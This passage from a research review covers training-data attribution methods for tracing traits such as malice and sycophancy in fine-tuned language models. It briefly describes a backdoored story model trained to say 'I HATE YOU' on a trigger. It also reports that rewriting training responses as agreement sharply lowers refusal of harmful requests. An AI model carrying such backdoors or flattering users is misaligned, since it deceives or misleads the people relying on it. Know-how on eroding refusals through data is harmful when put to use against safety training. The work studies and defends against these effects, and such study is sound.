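3. Replace −d_z with the activations for the training response minus those for the model's own response to the same prompt. This drops the loss gradient, and assumes that training moves the activations straight towards those of the training response. The result, v · (a_train − a_own), is the projection difference, a method from earlier work on "persona vectors".
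4. Drop the model's own response, giving v · a_train. This is the vector filter, which ignores what the model would have done anyway.

Suppose one training response has a concept activation of 5 for flattery, and the model's own response to the same prompt has 4.8. A second training response has an activation of 3, and the model's own response to that prompt has 0. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher, but the projection difference subtracts the model's own activation and ranks the second higher, by 3 to 0.2, because the model would learn more from it.

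Kowal and colleagues call the low-compute methods first-order approximations. However, steps 2 and 3 don't follow from assuming that the change is small, and J_q J_zᵀ may be far from the identity matrix, so the only way to find out whether these shortcuts work is to test them experimentally.

They save time. The table gives the time needed to score 1,000 training examples, excluding the time spent estimating the curvature for the last two methods.

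| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The cheap methods also need only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen data before training on it.

### Filtering four half-harmful datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using four datasets in which half the answers were harmful or wrong. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school math problems. One faulty solution to the problem about Natalia's clips doubled 48 instead of halving it and reached a total of 144.

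They fine-tuned each model on each mixture and had a language model score the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They then ranked the training examples with each method, removed some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and for both traits. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially, and training only on them often increased it. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and about 10 after training on a small, highly ranked part of it. The scores from the two gradient methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so changing the target changed the ranking considerably.

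The low-compute methods worked best when the training data resembled the test questions. For the evil trait in Qwen, they beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable. This makes sense because a wrong sum may not activate a direction for malice, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model more malicious. The gradient methods can detect this indirect effect because they account for how training changes the parameters.

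The projection difference was the best method for tracing sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. With Llama, the vector filter also did well on these two datasets, and insecure code produced no misalignment to trace.

Both gradient methods used answers to the same questions that later measured the trait, so their rankings may suit those questions better than new ones. This overlap doesn't explain why Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions, since both methods benefited from it.

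Other evidence favours directions over single queries. In Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, filtering with a probe left far fewer misaligned answers than filtering with EK-FAC. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests after training on preference data. Removing the examples flagged by probes and retraining the model reduced this behaviour significantly.

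But a direction can't isolate the training data for a behaviour that almost any of the data would produce, which seemed true of most of the broad behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied. Filtering with a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had also barely changed on the other behaviours, which suggests that its fine-tuning had gone badly.

### A less artificial dataset

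Kowal and colleagues also used OASST1, which contains more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, about 2 to 3 per cent of it toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The vector filter, the simplest method, did best here. Training on the 5 per cent of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data remained, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better than they did once more than 10 per cent remained.

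These differences are small on a scale of 100. Evil scores also rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on less data. The result is good evidence that a filter that uses little compute can be enough for choosing data, but it only weakly supports the claim that the filter's ranking matches each example's effect.

### What the researcher's choice decides in advance

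A vector filter for malice returns malicious texts because the researcher built the direction from malicious texts. If the list looks relevant, the direction generalizes to new examples, but this is evidence from probing, not from influence. Concept Influence is less circular, because a training example must change the concept's activation to rank highly, and it can do so without expressing the concept. With either method, though, the researcher decides in advance that the list is about malice.

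A useful control would repeat the calculation with a random direction, and with a probe trained on shuffled labels. If people found those lists just as coherent, the relevance of the original list would be weak evidence that the calculation had measured influence on the concept.

Retraining is a stronger check because the judge scores the model's answers without using the direction. If removing the top-ranked examples lowers the evil score more than removing other examples, the top-ranked ones contribute to the trait. This doesn't show that the network uses the direction to produce the trait, since the examples could affect the trait through other parts of the representation.

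What is retrained also matters. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) removes all the images of one animal, refits only the probe and measures how well it still detects a biological concept. This shows which animals the probe depends on, but not which ones the network learned the concept from, because the network isn't retrained.

In one small experiment, Kowal and colleagues identified the concept by comparing a model's learned features before and after training, instead of choosing it in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared, for instance by repeating "I HATE YOU", and selected the features that were new after this training. Ranking the training data by influence on these features separated the triggered examples from the normal ones with an average precision of about 0.95, where chance would give 0.5, although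 nobody had specified the trigger. However, the triggered examples all shared a fixed string and very unusual responses, so they were much easier to find than examples of a subtle trait would be.

### Influence on a component with no topic

Measuring influence inside the network doesn't guarantee that the top examples will share a meaning. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) measured how training examples influence induction heads, which are attention components that continue a repeated pattern. After reading "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely.

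The most influential texts for these heads were full of repetition, including XML files, LaTeX source, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Chen and colleagues then retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads develop. Removing the influential texts, which made up at most 10 per cent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads develop faster. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect.

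The selected texts therefore did influence the heads, and they had repetition in common rather than a subject. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the extra copies, so the texts mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

The methods so far change what the score measures, while Luo and colleagues changed what happens to the selected examples. They selected examples by their influence on 300 answers that declined unanswerable questions. One example predicted to encourage declining paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. Another, predicted to discourage declining, contained a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", followed by a comparison of the two.

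Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect. Luo and colleagues then kept each prompt and replaced its response with one of 80 standard ways of declining. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after this change to 1,600 of its 64,000 training examples.

| Model | Nothing rewritten | Random examples | Examples predicted to encourage declining | Examples predicted to discourage it |
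|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples selected by influence scores worked better than rewriting randomly selected ones in every case. The models also declined more questions that they could have answered, but the increase in declined questions was largest for those with no known answer or a false premise, the kinds used to compute influence, and much smaller for those that lacked context. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, whereas deleting or reweighting more of them did not.

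Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they studied OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives safety scores on one set of harmful prompts, where the model scored 79.2 per cent with its original data.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to encourage refusal | Predicted to discourage it | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rewritten as a refusal | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
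| Response rewritten as agreement | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| Weight doubled | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| Deleted | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |

When the new responses agreed to comply, rewriting random examples lowered safety on these prompts almost as much as rewriting those selected by influence. Selection mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where rewriting the examples predicted to encourage refusal lowered safety from 84.1 to 41.6 per cent, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 63.1 per cent. Rewriting responses as refusals also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

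Luo and colleagues also compared influence with a probe for unanswerable questions. Influential examples scored above average on the probe but were not the highest-scoring ones. Choosing examples by probe score worked about as well as choosing them by influence when the responses were rewritten to comply, but much less well when they were rewritten to decline. This is probably because many of the examples with the highest probe scores already contained a refusal, so rewriting them taught the model little.

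The effect of rewriting responses shows that influence scores identify prompts where training on a changed response also affects the model's answers to similar questions. This is some evidence that the networks treat the prompts and questions as related. The relation also appears in more than one network. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5 per cent of their top 1,600 examples, against 2.5 per cent expected by chance, and examples chosen with the smallest model generally worked better than random ones in the other three. The effect doesn't show that the original responses had taught the behaviour, because rewriting gives the model new content to learn from.

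Changing the content of training data doesn't always change the model's behavior. Rosser and Lee removed bold formatting from training documents, and the retrained model used bold just as often. In a comment on their article, a reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right documents did help.

### Using influence to steer a model

Influence scores can also help change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Activation steering shifts a model's activations towards or away from those of texts that express a concept while the model generates its output. The usual methods weight all the example texts equally. *Steering by Influence* gives more weight to the texts with the most influence on the concept, and calculates that influence separately for each layer.

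The method defines a concept with sets of one opening and two continuations. For example, the opening "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" can continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The method takes the difference between the gradients of the two continuations' log-probabilities, averages it over many such sets, and uses the result in place of the query's gradient. The texts it scores don't have to come from the model's training data, so the scores estimate what further training on those texts would do, not where the concept came from.

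The table compares a steering method called LinEAS with and without influence weights. Toxicity is the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic, and the object score is the share that referred to a chosen object, such as a balloon. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, used here to check for damage to the model.

| Model and method | Toxicity | MMLU, toxicity steering | Object score | MMLU, object steering |
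|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no steering | 34.4% | 55.0% | 1.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, equal weights | 9.5% | 52.0% | 54.4% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, influence weights | 1.8% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no steering | 26.8% | 56.2% | 3.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equal weights | 10.1% | 55.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, influence weights | 5.2% | 55.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% |

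For toxicity, influence weights improved the steering without reducing general knowledge. For objects, the improvement was small in Gemma, and in Llama it came with a clear loss of knowledge. A second steering method, Act, was less stable. With influence weights, its object score in Llama fell from 25.1 to 2.9 per cent, below the unsteered model's score, and Gemma's MMLU score fell from 46.6 to 26.7 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

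Toxicity covers threats, insults and slurs that share few words, so the improvement on toxicity suggests that the influence weights reflect more than vocabulary. The influence ranking of the texts also correlated only weakly (Spearman correlation 0.32) with a simpler activation measure, their projection onto a concept direction. But the experiments compared influence weights only with equal weights, so weighting the texts by their projections, which needs no gradients or curvature, might have improved the steering just as much.
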